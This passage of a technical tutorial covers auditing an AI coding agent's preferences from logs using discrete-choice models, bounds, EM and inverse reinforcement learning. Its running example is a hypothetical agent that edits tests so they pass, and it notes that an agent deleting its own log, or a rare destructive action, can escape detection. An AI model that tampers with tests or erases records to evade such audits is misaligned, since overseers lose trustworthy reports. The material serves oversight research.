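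Barseghyan and colleagues further assume that the size of a household's choice set doesn't depend on its risk aversion, and estimate that at least 76% of households considered fewer than all five deductibles. Much of the evidence comes from the $200 deductible. Moving from $100 to $200 saved a household the same amount in premiums, s, as moving from $200 to $250. A household that is indifferent to risk and has a claim probability of μ prefers $200 to $100 only if 100μ is less than s, and prefers $200 to $250 only if 50μ is greater than s. These can't both be true, so $200 is never its best option. The same holds for almost every household in the data at any plausible level of risk aversion. Yet 15.2% of households chose $200, more than chose $100 and $250 combined.

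Missing options would explain this, but the 76% depends on the model of utility. A household that considered all five deductibles and picked $200 because it disliked extremes would count as having overlooked an option.

### When the log records the options but not why they were there

Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, shows that recording each chooser's menu isn't enough if the menus depend on preferences. In Wang's example, half the users of a food delivery app prefer a sushi restaurant and half prefer a pizzeria. The app adds an expensive sushi restaurant, which nobody orders from, to the menus of 90% of the sushi lovers and 10% of the pizza lovers. The original sushi restaurant then gets 10% of the orders placed by users with the short menu and 90% of those placed by users with the long one, as though adding the expensive restaurant had made it more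 appealing.

Wang proves that a population of perfectly consistent choosers could produce any record of menus and choices. For each combination of menu and choice in the record, the population could include a group of people who all receive that menu and like that choice best. An observer therefore can't use the record to test whether choosers are consistent, but can still use it to bound what they would choose if everyone had the same menu.

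Wang treats this as a transportation problem, like shipping goods from warehouses to shops. For the coding agent, each warehouse is one of the six possible rankings of fixing, editing and asking, and its stock is the unknown share of sessions with that ranking. Each shop is a combination of menu and choice in the log, and its order is the known frequency of that combination. A ranking can supply a combination only if the choice is the highest-ranked option on that menu. A guess about the six shares is compatible with the log if the stocks can fill every order exactly.

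The sharp bounds are the lowest and highest values that any compatible guess gives. Wang shows that they reduce to simple sums. For the share of sessions in which the agent would choose option a from menu A:

- The lower bound is the share of all sessions in which the agent chose a from a menu that contained everything in A.
- The upper bound is one minus the share of all sessions in which a was on the menu but the agent chose something else in A.

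Suppose the coding agent's log now records whether anyone was on call. In the 21 sessions when no one was on call, the agent fixed the code 14 times and edited the test 7 times. In the 21 sessions when someone was on call, it fixed the code 12 times, edited the test 6 times and asked 3 times.

| Choice if every session had the same menu | Bounds | Share if availability was random |
|---|---|---|
| Fix, when it can fix or edit | 62% to 69% | 67% |
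| Fix, when it can also ask | 29% to 62% | 57% |
| Ask, when it can also fix or edit | 7% to 57% | 14% |

The bounds for fixing against editing are narrow because both options were on every menu, so only the three sessions in which the agent asked are uncertain. The bounds for asking are wide because half the sessions lacked that option. An operator tired of interruptions might have left the rota empty for the workspaces where the agent would have asked most. The bounds are much tighter in the delivery example. The sushi restaurant's share is exactly 50% on the short menu and between 45% and 50% on the long one, so the expensive rival can't have raised it.

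Wang obtains a unique answer by restricting how menus depend on preferences. The probability that a chooser gets a menu may depend only on what they would choose from it, and it must never be zero. The same rule must also apply in several markets where preferences differ. In one city, say, 5% of all users get the short menu and order sushi, and 45% get it and order pizza. In another, the figures are 6% and 36%. Let x be one over the probability that a sushi lover gets the short menu, and y the same for a pizza lover. Multiplying each observed share by x or y gives the true share of sushi or pizza lovers, and these must add up to one in each city:

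0.05x + 0.45y = 1
0.06x + 0.36y = 1

Sushi lovers make up 50% of users in one city and 60% in the other. The solution is x = 10 and y = 10/9, so sushi lovers get the short menu 10% of the time and pizza lovers 90% of the time. In general, the observer needs at least as many markets as there are options on the menu, and preferences must differ enough across markets for the equations to have only one solution.

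A company that applied one permission policy to several teams of coding agents might meet these conditions, but an operator that always withholds permissions from agents it expects to misuse them would not. The observer can partly test the restriction, because the recovered probabilities must lie between zero and one. Wang's results are purely theoretical and assume that choosers evaluate everything on the menu, which a record of permissions can't confirm.

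### Bounds that are too wide to act on

An auditor learns very little from knowing that the weight of asking is between 0.13 and infinity. One could reasonably object that a method that gives such wide bounds is no use for deciding whether to deploy an agent, and that a rough estimate would be better than none.

In the insurance study, estimates narrower than the bounds depend on assumptions about how choice sets arise. Barseghyan and colleagues also fitted two models that specify this process exactly. The average risk premium is between $115 and $117 if every set of a given size is equally likely, and between $211 and $216 if households consider each deductible independently. Both models were fitted to the same households and choices, so the difference of almost $100 is due entirely to the assumptions. One of the models is wrong, because the distribution of risk aversion it implies lies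 outside the bounds.

Economists have long accepted added restrictions in exchange for precision. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) observes that results separating preferences from consideration have typically restricted preferences, consideration or the available variation. An observer may have good grounds for such a restriction, such as knowing how the operator grants permissions. Without such grounds, the extra precision comes from the restriction, not the log. Sampling error is a separate problem, and *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (2026) develops ways to account for it in bounds on choice probabilities without adding assumptions to make the answer unique.

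Wide bounds can also be enough for a particular decision. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the operator would refuse to give all its agents permission if they edited tests in more than 5% of sessions. It can refuse now, since the lower bound is 7%. If its limit were 30%, it couldn't decide from the log alone. It could then give permission to a few randomly chosen agents from the half that lacks it, perhaps on copies of the code where edits do no harm. If these agents behaved as they would in ordinary work and edited the test in 3/7 of sessions, the estimate for all the agents would be 2/7, or about 29%, just under the limit.

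## Choices that are missing from the log or recorded too coarsely

So far we have assumed that the log includes every choice the agent made, and the observer's difficulty has been with the options the agent passed over. Logs can also omit choices, describe them vaguely, or leave out what the agent read before it acted.

### Choices that never reach the log

Suppose the coding agent can always ask a person, and the log captures every fix and every request but only half of the edits to tests. In 70 sessions, the agent fixes the code 40 times, edits the test 20 times and asks 10 times, so the log contains 40 fixes, 10 edits and 10 requests. The recorded odds of fixing over editing are 4 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, and editing looks only as attractive as asking, although its weight is twice as large.

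Let R(i) be the recording rate of option i, meaning the probability that a choice of i reaches the log. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a recorded choice is i equals

R(i) · exp(u(i)) / Σ R(j) · exp(u(j)) = exp(u(i) + log R(i)) / Σ exp(u(j) + log R(j)),

with both sums over every option j. The recorded choices therefore also follow a logit rule, but with each option's utility shifted by the log of its recording rate. An observer who knows the rates can subtract the shift. For edits, log ½ is −0.69, and subtracting it restores their weight from 1 to 2. If the log loses half of everything, the shift is the same for every option and cancels.

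Transport researchers call this problem choice-based sampling, and they often create it on purpose. A random sample may contain no buyers of a rare product such as a Ferrari, so they sample its buyers at a higher rate. *Sampling*, a set of lecture slides by Bierlaire, gives an example with a million employees who can switch pension plans. Of those who face a penalty for switching, 15% switch, compared with 25% of the others. Sampling switchers at twice the rate of non-switchers raises the estimated baseline utility of switching by 0.69, which is log 2, but leaves the estimated effect of the penalty unchanged. Similarly, if faster replies double the weight of asking, a log that misses half of all requests still shows the doubling, as long as the recording rate stays the same.

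If the recording rate depends only on the circumstances, not on the choice, it doesn't distort the weights. For example, a logging service that fails at night loses fixes, edits and requests at the same rate. But if the agent asks less at night because nobody is on call, the surviving log overstates how often it asks overall.

The correction is this simple only under the logit rule. Bierlaire, Bolduc and McFadden (2006), in *The estimation of Generalized Extreme Value models from choice-based samples*, studied models that relax IIA, such as the nested logit, in which similar options compete more closely with each other. They simulated 507,600 travellers choosing between a train, a planned high-speed line and a car, and drew samples in which train users made up 60% instead of 13%. When the sampling was ignored, the estimated effects of cost and travel time were biased, as were the baseline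 utilities. Their estimator treats the log of each sampling rate as one more unknown. It recovered the effects of cost and travel time, and the car's sampling rate relative to the train's, because the model grouped the car with the train.

Under the plain logit rule, the observer can't estimate the rates R(i) from the log, because the log identifies only the sum u(i) + log R(i). For example, an agent that seldom edits tests and has a complete log produces the same records as an agent that often edits tests but has a log that misses most of those edits.

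### When the observer can know the recording rate

Missing choices are easiest to correct for when the operator chose the recording rate. For example, an operator might save storage by keeping every edit but only one fix in ten. The observer can then use inverse probability weighting, counting each recorded fix ten times. Manski and Steven Lerman proposed this method for choice-based samples in 1977, and Hosek's *An introduction to estimation with choice-based sample data* (1979) explains how to use it.

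If the losses are accidental, the operator can measure them by making a known number of edits and counting how many reach the log. The operator can also compare the log with a second record, such as the version-control history. For example, if the history contains 12 edits by the agent and the log contains 6 of these, the log captures about half of all edits, provided the two records miss edits independently. This holds even if the history is also incomplete.

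The observer may also know from another source how often the agent makes each choice. *An efficient method of moments estimator for discrete choice models* notes that researchers often sample according to the option chosen because they already know that one option is very rare. Dividing an option's share of the log by its true share gives its recording rate, up to a factor common to all the options.

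None of these methods works for an action that destroys its own record. If the coding agent deletes the directory that holds its log, the deletion has a recording rate of zero, and the log looks like that of an agent that never deletes anything.

### Bounds from a count of episodes

Sometimes the observer knows how many episodes took place but not what the agent chose in the missing ones. In the example, the log holds 60 of 70 episodes. If the 10 missing episodes were all edits, the odds of fixing over editing would be 40 to 20, or 2 to 1. If they were all fixes, the odds would be 50 to 10, or 5 to 1. Without further assumptions, the observer can conclude only that the odds lie between 2 to 1 and 5 to 1.

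These bounds hold however the losses depend on the agent's choices. Here the true odds are at the bottom of the range because every missing episode was an edit. Fixing is the most frequent choice whatever the missing episodes were, but the odds of editing over asking could be anywhere between 1 to 2 and 2 to 1, so we can't tell which of those two is more frequent.

The range widens quickly as more episodes go missing. If the log held the same 60 episodes out of 120, the odds of fixing over editing could be anywhere between 4:7 and 10:1. If the total number of episodes were unknown, the log would place no limits on the odds.

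### Filling in hidden behaviour

The log often contains some evidence about what happened in a missing episode, but the bounds don't use it. Suppose 70 sessions leave 20 entries for fixes, 10 for edits, 10 for requests and 30 that read only "files changed", and that these vague entries are a random half of all fixes and edits. An observer who discards them estimates the odds of fixing over asking as 2 to 1, when the true odds are 4 to 1.

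Expectation-maximisation (EM) uses the vague entries instead of discarding them. It alternates between filling in the hidden data using the current estimate and updating the estimate as if the filled-in data were real. Starting from equal weights for fixing and editing, it splits the 30 vague entries evenly, for totals of 35 fixes and 25 edits. It then splits the vague entries in the ratio 35 to 25, which brings the totals to 37.5 and 22.5. The next round gives 38.75 and 21.25, and the totals approach the correct values of 40 and 20.

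Bogert, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data*, apply this idea to sequences of actions. They build on maximum entropy IRL, which extends the logit rule to whole trajectories. When actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as reaching a goal or taking a step. With a complete record, the observer fits the weights so that the model's expected count of each feature equals the count in the record. If part of a trajectory is hidden, that count is unknown, so the algorithm estimates it:

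1. Choose random starting weights for the features.
2. Expectation step: for each trajectory, consider every way of completing the hidden part. Calculate the probability of each completion given the visible part and the current weights, and use these probabilities to average the feature counts.
3. Maximisation step: treat the averages as the observed counts and fit new weights to them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights stop changing.
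5. Start again from other random weights, because the algorithm can get stuck on a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood. Keep the solution with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits least to particular trajectories.

The algorithm was first tested in a simulation where a drone watches a fugitive move through a grid of 12 sectors towards a safe one, but forest hides the fugitive in some of them. The error was the value the fugitive would lose by following the inferred rewards instead of the true ones. With up to 50 trajectories of five steps each, the error of EM fell to zero. A version of maximum entropy IRL that ignored the hidden steps kept a substantial error, because it can't learn the weight of a feature that occurs only out of sight. An earlier method by Bogert and Doshi also reached zero, but it requires the same sectors to be hidden in every trajectory.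 EM still worked when the forest changed between trajectories.

In the second test, a person sorted 24 balls into two bins while cameras recorded the movements. Half the balls were soft clay that a firm grip would deform, but the cameras couldn't measure grip force. They did record how long each movement took, and gentle movements are slower on average. Each method learned from one demonstration, and a robot arm then sorted 24 balls using the inferred rewards.

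| Method | Correctly sorted | Dropped | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the hidden grip | 23 | 1 | 11 |
| Bogert and Doshi's earlier method | 21 | 3 | 5 |
| EM | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| Grip recorded | 23 | 1 | 0 |

EM did as well as a method that had the missing information. The test used one demonstration and 24 balls per method, so it shows what is possible more than how well EM usually works. EM also depended on the duration of each movement as a clue, and on a model of how the hidden action affects that duration. For a coding agent, the size of a change or the time between two log entries might provide a similar clue.

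Long gaps are a problem for EM because the number of possible completions grows rapidly. Mai, Low and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data*, avoid listing them. For a taxi that disappears at one road link and reappears at another, their method needs the total probability of all the routes between the two. Let π(s) be the total probability of all routes from the point of disappearance to link s. Then

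π(s) = Σ P(s | s′) · π(s′), summed over the links s′ that lead into s,

with π equal to 1 at the point of disappearance. This is a set of linear equations, which a computer can solve without tracing any individual route. One such set covers all the gaps in trips with the same destination.

Mai and colleagues tested this on 1,832 taxi trips in a network of 7,288 links, deleting a stretch of each trip and judging each method by how well its inferred rewards explained the complete trips. When each link had less than a 40% chance of deletion, ignoring the gaps worked about as well as the other methods. When the chance approached 90%, the exact calculation was clearly best. EM did worse than ignoring the gaps because the researchers had considered only routes of up to five or eight links to limit computation. *Estimation of Recursive Route Choice Models with Incomplete Trip Observations* (2022)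 extends the exact calculation to route models that relax IIA. *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* also averages over the hidden stretches and allows for errors in what the observer sees. It outperformed an earlier method for hidden data when a robot learned to sort onions.

All these methods assume that, given the observed data, the reason for a gap is unrelated to what happened in it. Forests satisfy this assumption because they hide every fugitive who enters them, whatever the fugitive's aims. The log that misses half the edits violates it. If EM fills in the log's 10 missing episodes, it distributes them in the same proportions as the recorded ones and produces the same wrong weights as before, 4, 1 and 1. It would need the recording rates to do better.

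### Choices recorded only by category

EM could divide the vague entries because half of the file changes had detailed entries. Suppose instead that the log has only 60 entries for "files changed" and 10 for requests. If EM starts with equal weights for fixing and editing, it splits the 60 entries evenly, which matches its weights, so it stops. If it starts with odds of 5 to 1, it stops at 5 to 1. EM returns whatever split the observer assumed at the start because the log contains no information about it.

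In *The Delegation Blind Spot*, Gupta (2026) examines when coarse records can still answer a particular question. The study considers companies that want to learn about users from the choices of the users' AI agents, so the aim is to infer the users' intent, not the agent's own objective. In the opening example, two customers ask their agents to book a hotel. One wants quiet and the other wants to be near a meeting, but the same hotel suits both best. Because the bookings are identical, the hotel platform can't tell from them whether to invest in soundproofing or in transport links.

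Let p be the list of unknown shares of each type of user, and q the list of shares of each category in the log. A is a table of the probabilities that an agent acting for each type of user produces each category. Then

q = Ap.

The company wants to compare two possible changes to its product. Let d(k) be the difference in value between them for users of type k. The company needs to know the average of d over all users, Σ d(k) · p(k), which Gupta calls a contrast.

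If A is known, this contrast is identified for every possible log exactly when the observer can assign a number v(a) to each logged category a such that

d(k) = Σ v(a) · A(a, k) for every type k, summed over the categories a.

The average of v over the records that each type of user generates must equal that type's d. The average of v over the log then equals the contrast. The observer doesn't have to work out the share of every type. If two types produce the same records and would gain equally from the change, the observer doesn't need to distinguish them.

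Gupta's simplest counterexample has two types of user, and the agents of both types produce one category 80% of the time and another 20%. The change is worth −0.3 to the first type and 0.5 to the second. Since the log is the same whatever the mix of users, the average value of the change could be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.5, and more records of the same kind won't narrow this range. A company therefore risks losing up to 0.3 per user if it makes the change and forgoing up to 0.5 if it doesn't.

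The equation also applies to the coding agent's own choices if p holds its shares of fixing, editing and asking. When the log has only "files changed" and "asked", the share of asking is identified at 1/7, but the share of editing could be anything from zero to 6/7. If the log fully describes a random half of the file changes, the share of editing is also identified, because it is twice the share of entries that specify an edit.

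To test how well such an analysis works, Gupta used 4,800 requests to two language models, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano. Each request gave the model a user's preferences as numerical weights and asked it to choose one of four options, presented as travel, cloud-computing plans or workflow software. Gupta used some requests to estimate A and the rest to simulate three populations with different mixes of four types of user. The log recorded the type of product chosen, either alone or with the context. For each of the 36 combinations of model, setting, population and log, Gupta calculated an interval for the difference in value between investing in capacity and investing in flexibility.

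All 36 intervals included zero, so none showed which investment was better. Mini chose the best option for the user in 73% of the simulated populations' tasks and Nano in 56%, but Mini's log was no more conclusive. Even for a program that always chose the best option, none of the 18 intervals showed which investment was better. The calculation is deliberately cautious, and Gupta notes that the experiment doesn't establish whether the logs lacked the necessary information or were too short.

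In a follow-up with 2,400 more requests, the models reported which of the user's preferences had the largest weight, and both were correct every time. These reports settled three of nine comparisons for each model, while the same number of logged actions settled none. A simple program that read the weights directly from the input settled seven of the nine, because the observer no longer had to allow for errors in the models' reports. Gupta planned this follow-up after seeing the first results and describes it as exploratory.

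A separate simulation shows that identification alone may not help much in practice. In one setting, the log revealed a user's type 1% of the time and was random otherwise. Unlimited data would determine the contrast exactly, but with 2,560 observations of each type to estimate A and 5,120 log entries, the typical interval was as wide as if the log had contained no information.

*The Delegation Blind Spot* is a preprint by a single author, Gupta. Its users are synthetic, and Gupta wrote their preferences as numbers. The program could read those numbers only because they had been written down. Nobody has written down the coding agent's objective in this way, so a similar program couldn't extract it. These limits don't affect the mathematics, which Gupta presents as an application of established results.

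### Information the agent had and the log lacks

The coding agent edited tests only on the maintainer's advice, but the log omitted the maintainer's notes, so the agent looked willing to tamper with tests. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same problem in medicine. Doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest, but the data omit blood pressure. An analyst using standard IRL may conclude that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. If the doctors are experts, it is just as plausible that they saw something missing from the data.

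Benac and colleagues assume that the decisions were close to optimal and ask how little extra information would make them look that way, rather than trying to reconstruct the missing information. The extra information must be limited, because a hidden variable that listed all the agent's actions in advance would explain any behaviour perfectly.

Their method represents the missing information as adjustments to the reward, which can differ between episodes. It places a number of points among the recorded situations. Near each point, an adjustment makes a particular action more or less rewarding, and its effect fades with distance. The calculation has two phases:

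1. Fit one reward function to all the episodes by standard IRL, with every adjustment set to zero.
2. Freeze that reward function and fit the adjustments for each episode, with a penalty on their total size. The penalty pushes unnecessary adjustments towards zero.

With the reward function frozen, the adjustments have to account only for behaviour that the recorded data left unexplained. Their average size per episode measures how much information may be missing.

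The first test of the method used simulated agents, so the correct answer was known. The agents moved through a square and turned left or right according to a hidden variable. At the turning point, standard IRL matched 68% of their actions, and the adjustments raised this to almost 100%. The average size of the adjustments was 1.2 when one hidden variable controlled one turn, 1.1 when it controlled two turns, and 2.7 when two independent variables controlled one turn each. The average size therefore tracked the amount of hidden information, not the number of decisions it affected.

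The medical tests used a simulator of chemotherapy for a slow-growing brain tumour and real records of 1,684 intensive-care admissions of patients with low blood pressure. In those records, clinicians chose each hour to give no treatment, a drug that raises blood pressure, intravenous fluid, or both the drug and the fluid. The researchers hid some of the recorded variables and checked whether the adjustments grew.

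| Data | Variables available | Actions matched by standard IRL | Actions matched with adjustments | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | All but one | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Simulator | Time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Simulator | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
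| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The adjustments grew as the researchers hid more of the useful variables, but hardly changed when they added weak predictors to the intensive-care data. In the simulator, when time was the only variable available, the largest adjustments came around months 3, 9 and 22, where standard IRL made most of its errors. The adjustments can therefore help locate the decisions for which a log needs more detail.

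The improvement in matched actions is weaker evidence. The intensive-care model could use up to 120 adjustments per admission, one for each of four actions at 30 points, but the data contain only about 60 decisions per admission. Even with the penalty, such a flexible model would match many actions whether or not any information was missing. No one knows what the clinicians saw beyond the recorded variables, so the 5.63 can't be compared with a true value.

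This method assumes that decisions are near-optimal, so an auditor can't use it to find out whether the coding agent's edits were justified. It would explain the edits by making editing more rewarding in two sevenths of the sessions, and it would do the same if there were no notes and the agent edited tests at random. The size of the adjustments shows how much undisclosed context would be needed to justify the edits, but the auditor still has to find out whether that context existed. Benac and colleagues also warn that the method may be hard to apply when a situation has many dimensions, as it does for an agent that reads whole code repositories.

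### What to record

An operator can prevent many of these problems more easily than an observer can correct them. The simplest measure is to number each episode before the agent acts and store the number where the agent can't change it. Any gap in the numbers then means a record was lost, and the observer can at least calculate worst-case bounds.

Each log entry should name the specific action. If recording every action in full detail is impractical or exposes private data, the operator can keep the detail for a random sample, as in the log that described half of the file changes. Selection for the sample must not depend on what the agent did. If the operator keeps details only for suspicious-looking sessions, the recording rates depend on the agent's choices, and the operator would need to record those rates too.

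The log should also include what the agent read, or at least identify the exact version of each file and message so that an auditor can retrieve it. The maintainer's note would have shown whether the agent had a reason to edit the test. When the input already contains a relevant fact in structured form, Gupta's comparison supports copying it directly rather than asking a model to report it.

The log needs to record any conditions that the operator varies. Suppose the coding agent chooses between two numbered options, and the operator randomises whether fixing the code is option 1 or option 2. If the log records only the number chosen, each number appears about half the time, whatever the agent prefers. Recording the order as well restores all the lost information. Gupta makes the same point about experiments on user interfaces, and recommends recording the agent version, the interface version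 and the constraints on each choice.

Gupta also proposes keeping four kinds of evidence separate: what the agent did, what the user told it, what the agent inferred, and what the user later confirmed. For the coding agent, "the maintainer wrote that the test is out of date" and "the agent concluded that the test is out of date" should be separate log entries. An auditor can check the maintainer's statement against the original note, while the agent's conclusion might be mistaken or an excuse. Gupta tested only one small part of this proposal, the report of a user's main preference, so its value for auditing real agents is unknown.

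## Sequences of choices and the value of future options

The coding agent has to run the tests before it can find one that fails, and the value it places on running them depends on what it can do about a failure. An agent's earlier decisions therefore provide information about its later options. An observer who is wrong about the later options will also misinterpret the earlier decisions.

In a slightly longer version of the example, each session starts with a finished piece of code, which the agent can submit untested or test first. Submitting ends the session. Testing always turns up a failure. The agent then fixes the code, edits the test or asks a person, with rewards of log 4, log 2 and 0 respectively, and the session ends. Submitting and testing have no reward of their own.

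### The soft Bellman equations

Under the logit rule, the earlier formula for Q values still holds, and a second equation gives the value of each state:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over the possible next states s′

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over the actions a available in s.

These are the soft Bellman equations. The agent chooses action a in state s with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), which is the logit rule with Q in place of utility. In the ordinary Bellman equation, V(s) is the largest Q value in the state. The soft V(s) is always a little higher, by at most the log of the number of actions. Kang proves that the equations have exactly one solution. Applying them repeatedly to any initial guess multiplies the largest error by at most γ each time.

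For the coding agent, a failing test has a value of log(4 + 2 + 1) = log 7, or about 1.95. The session is short enough to ignore discounting, so testing has a Q value of log 7 and a weight of 7, while submitting has a weight of 1. The agent therefore tests in seven out of eight sessions. On average, eight sessions contain four fixes, two edits, one request and one untested submission.

### Why two fields use the same equations

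Economists derive these equations by adding fresh Gumbel noise to the value of every option at every decision. The agent knows the noise in its current options but not in its future ones, so it values a future state by the expected value of the best total there. The largest of several noisy totals falls below x with probability exp(−W · exp(−x)), where W is the sum of the weights. This is a Gumbel distribution shifted by log W, so if the noise has mean zero, the expected best total is log W. A failing test is worth more than its best option's value of log 4 = 1.39 because the noise sometimes makes another option better.

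Maximum-entropy IRL has no hidden noise. The agent chooses a probability p(a) for each action and receives

Σ p(a) · Q(s, a) − Σ p(a) · log p(a).

The second sum, including its minus sign, is the entropy of the choice, which is larger when the agent spreads its probabilities more evenly. The probabilities that maximize the total are proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), and the maximum is again log W. At the failing test, the expected reward is 0.99 and the entropy is 0.96, which add up to the same total of 1.95. In the economists' account, 0.96 is the average noise in the option the agent picks.

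The two accounts therefore agree on values as well as on choice probabilities. *Gradients can train reward models* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) uses this equivalence to treat estimation in both fields as a single problem. Rawat and Rust find the noise account easier to justify for people, who have no obvious reason to care about the entropy of their own choices.

Some IRL methods use the logit rule without the soft equations. Rawat and Rust point out that Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL pairs the logit rule with ordinary Bellman values, a combination that treats random choices as mistakes the agent doesn't anticipate. Such an agent would value a failing test at log 4 and run the tests in only four sessions out of five.

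### Rewards that fit any behaviour

Even a complete record of how often the agent takes each action in each state doesn't show why the agent runs the tests. Suppose the reward for each action is the log of its observed probability. The probabilities in a state add up to one, so every state has a value of log 1 = 0, and each Q value equals the reward. Exponentiating the rewards then gives back the observed probabilities. This works for any behaviour in which every action has some chance of being chosen.

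| Action | True reward | Log of observed probability |
|---|---|---|
| Submit untested | 0 | −2.08 |
| Run the tests | 0 | −0.13 |
| Fix the code | 1.39 | −0.56 |
| Edit the test | 0.69 | −1.25 |
| Ask a person | 0 | −1.95 |

With the true rewards, the agent runs the tests only because of what it can do afterwards. With the log probabilities as rewards, the immediate reward for testing is 1.95 higher than for submitting, and reaching a failing test has a value of zero. Both sets of rewards produce the same log.

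Many other rewards do too. Choose any number c(s) for each state and let

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + c(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) c(s′).

The agent loses c(s′), discounted, when it moves to the next state, but regains it when it acts there. Over a whole trajectory, the c terms all cancel except the one for the starting state, which no choice can affect. Kang credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with the 2002 proof that two bounded reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ in this way. A sequence of decisions therefore has an arbitrary zero point for every state, not just one as in a single decision.

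### Anchors and second environments

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward for one action in each state, called the anchor action. If that reward is zero, the value of the state follows from how often the agent chooses the anchor:

V(s) = −log π(anchor | s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, anchor) V(s′).

The Q value of every other action is V(s) + log π(a | s), and subtracting the discounted future value gives the action's reward. If asking is the anchor at a failing test, that state has value −log(1/7) = log 7. If submitting is the anchor at the start, the starting state has value −log(1/8) = log 8. Testing at the start then has a Q value of log 8 + log(7/8) = log 7. This equals the future value from the failing test, so the reward for testing is zero.

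Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which choice probabilities the model can fit. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards and possibly wrong predictions. Both points apply to the coding agent. Suppose the true reward for asking a person is −1, the rewards for fixing and editing are also lower by 1, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for testing. Its behaviour is unchanged, so an observer who sets the reward for asking to zero fits the log perfectly but misses the reward for testing.

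An action is easier to defend as an anchor when it has little effect of its own. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction in which the researchers set the reward for stopping reading to zero. Asking a person is a less convincing anchor, since an agent may have been trained to ask or to avoid asking.

A change in the environment can provide the missing evidence instead. If the operator arranges for all tests to pass, and a session ends when they do, the agent gains nothing from testing except the reward for testing. The agent in the original example would then test in half of its sessions, the agent with a reward of 1 for testing in 73%, and the agent with the log-probability rewards in 88%. Rawat and Rust report a theorem by Cao and colleagues (2021) that two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities identify the rewards up to a constant. The agent must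 have the same rewards in both environments and know how each one works. If nobody tells the coding agent that the tests now pass, it will keep testing in seven sessions out of eight, and the observer will wrongly conclude that it likes testing.

Machine-learning researchers have also tried to separate reward from future value by restricting the form of the reward. Fu and colleagues developed adversarial IRL, which trains a classifier to tell an expert's behaviour from an imitator's and builds the correction c(s) into the classifier's score. In a test that Rawat and Rust describe, a simulated four-legged robot that had lost the use of two legs learned to crawl using the reward from adversarial IRL, while a robot trained by an earlier imitation method failed completely. Kang shows, however, that the method recovers the true reward only if the reward depends on the state alone, the outcome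 of each action is certain, the states are suitably connected, and training reaches an exact optimum. The coding agent's rewards depend on its actions, so the ambiguity would remain.

### Reporting every compatible reward

An observer who can't defend any of these assumptions can report the whole set of rewards that fit. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for several imperfect agents at once, without the logit rule. For each agent, the observer states a limit ε on how far its average return falls short of the best possible. A reward function r is compatible with that agent if some function v meets two conditions:

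- In every state, v(s) is at least r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every action a, so v is at least the best achievable return.
- At the start, v exceeds the agent's own return by no more than ε, with both on the same scale.

Both conditions are linear in r and v, so standard software can search the set of compatible rewards or find its extremes. The observer keeps only the rewards compatible with every agent, so adding an agent cannot enlarge the set. A new agent shrinks the set if it spends enough time on actions the others never took and its ε is small enough. Kim and colleagues also prove that, with sufficiently varied agents, the set can come close to the rewards that make the ideal behaviour optimal, even if no agent in the data is close to ideal.

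These conditions, like Ng and Russell's inequalities, always allow a reward that is the same for every action, so Kim and colleagues need further rules to exclude it.

The observer also has to choose the limit ε. The coding agent earns an average reward of 0.87 per session, while always testing and then fixing would earn 1.39. Setting ε below the difference, 0.52, would exclude the true rewards, but the observer can't determine that threshold from the log.

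### An option missing from a later state

All these results assume a complete record. Suppose the record omits every request to a person but still shows whether the agent ran the tests in each session. The observer doesn't know about the omission, and correctly sets the reward for fixing at log 4 and for submitting at 0.

Fixes make up 4/6 of the recorded responses to a failing test instead of 4/7. The observer therefore values that state at log 4 − log(4/6) = log 6, or 1.79, when its true value is log 7, or 1.95. But the agent still tests in seven sessions out of eight, which gives testing a Q value of log 7. The observer can explain only log 6 of this by what happens next, so it credits the remaining 0.15 to testing itself, a false preference caused by the missing records in the state that follows.

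Missing an option that the agent takes with probability p lowers the inferred value of the state by −log(1 − p), if the observer knows the reward for one of the recorded options. If the agent could also undo all its changes, with a weight of 7, it would do so at half of all failing tests, and the failing test would have a value of log 14. An observer who missed only this option would value the failing test at log 7 and infer a reward of 0.69 for testing, enough to double its weight. Missing an option that the agent takes 1% of the time lowers the inferred value by only 0.01, so a rare but destructive action can go unlogged without noticeably distorting the rewards inferred for earlier steps.

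How far the error spreads depends on the anchors. In the example, it stops at testing because submitting leads straight to the end of the session and gives the starting state its correct value of log 8. If the observer had set the reward for testing to zero, the estimated value of the starting state would have been 0.15 too low. Submitting would then have appeared to have a reward of −0.15, and any earlier action leading to this state would also have had the wrong reward. By the formula for V(s), errors travel backwards along the paths that the anchor actions follow and are multiplied by γ at each step. With γ = 0.9, about a third of an error remains after ten steps. However, if every state on a long path has the same gap, the errors add up to 0.15/(1 − 0.9), or about 1.5.

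The error can also go the other way. If asking is the anchor and the log omits half of all requests, asking makes up 1/13 of the recorded responses. The observer then values a failing test at ln 13, or 2.56, and infers that the agent dislikes running tests.

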